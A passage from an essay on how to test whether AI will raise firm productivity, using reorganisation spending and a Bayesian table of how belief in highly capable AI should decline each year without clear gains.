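The thresholds are open to argument, but the first prediction matters most because it can be tested before any gains arrive. If firms aren't spending much on reorganisation, they aren't building a large stock of hidden assets that could raise output later. The median company in the survey by Baslandze and colleagues planned to spend far less on AI than the prediction's threshold, so heavy users would have to spend much more for the prediction to hold.

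Even before those dates, delay should become a weaker excuse with every year that passes without gains. Suppose the forecaster who is sure that delay applies is judging whether the AI systems of 2026 are highly capable. If they are, firms that use them seriously might have a one-in-five chance each year of starting to show clear gains. The average wait would then be five years, about what firms needed with computers. A one-in-twenty chance would mean an average wait of twenty years, as with electric power. If the systems aren't highly capable, the chance of no clear gains stays at 0.9.

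| No clear gains by | Belief if the average wait is 5 years | Belief if the average wait is 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 44% | 44% |
| 2027 | 38% | 42% |
| 2028 | 33% | 41% |
| 2030 | 24% | 39% |
| 2032 | 17% | 36% |

The first belief in the table comes from the chance of 0.7 used earlier. For each later year, the forecaster multiplies that chance by 0.8 for a five-year wait or 0.95 for a twenty-year wait, then uses Bayes' rule to get her new belief. By 2032 she has lost most of her confidence if the wait is five years but has hardly changed her mind if it is twenty, so the length of the delay matters more than whether one exists.

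The five-year column suits most office work better, though something closer to twenty years may be justified for heavily regulated organisations. A forecaster should choose before the results arrive. Otherwise she could start with five years, switch to twenty in 2031, and keep her probability that AI is capable above a third without having seen any gains.
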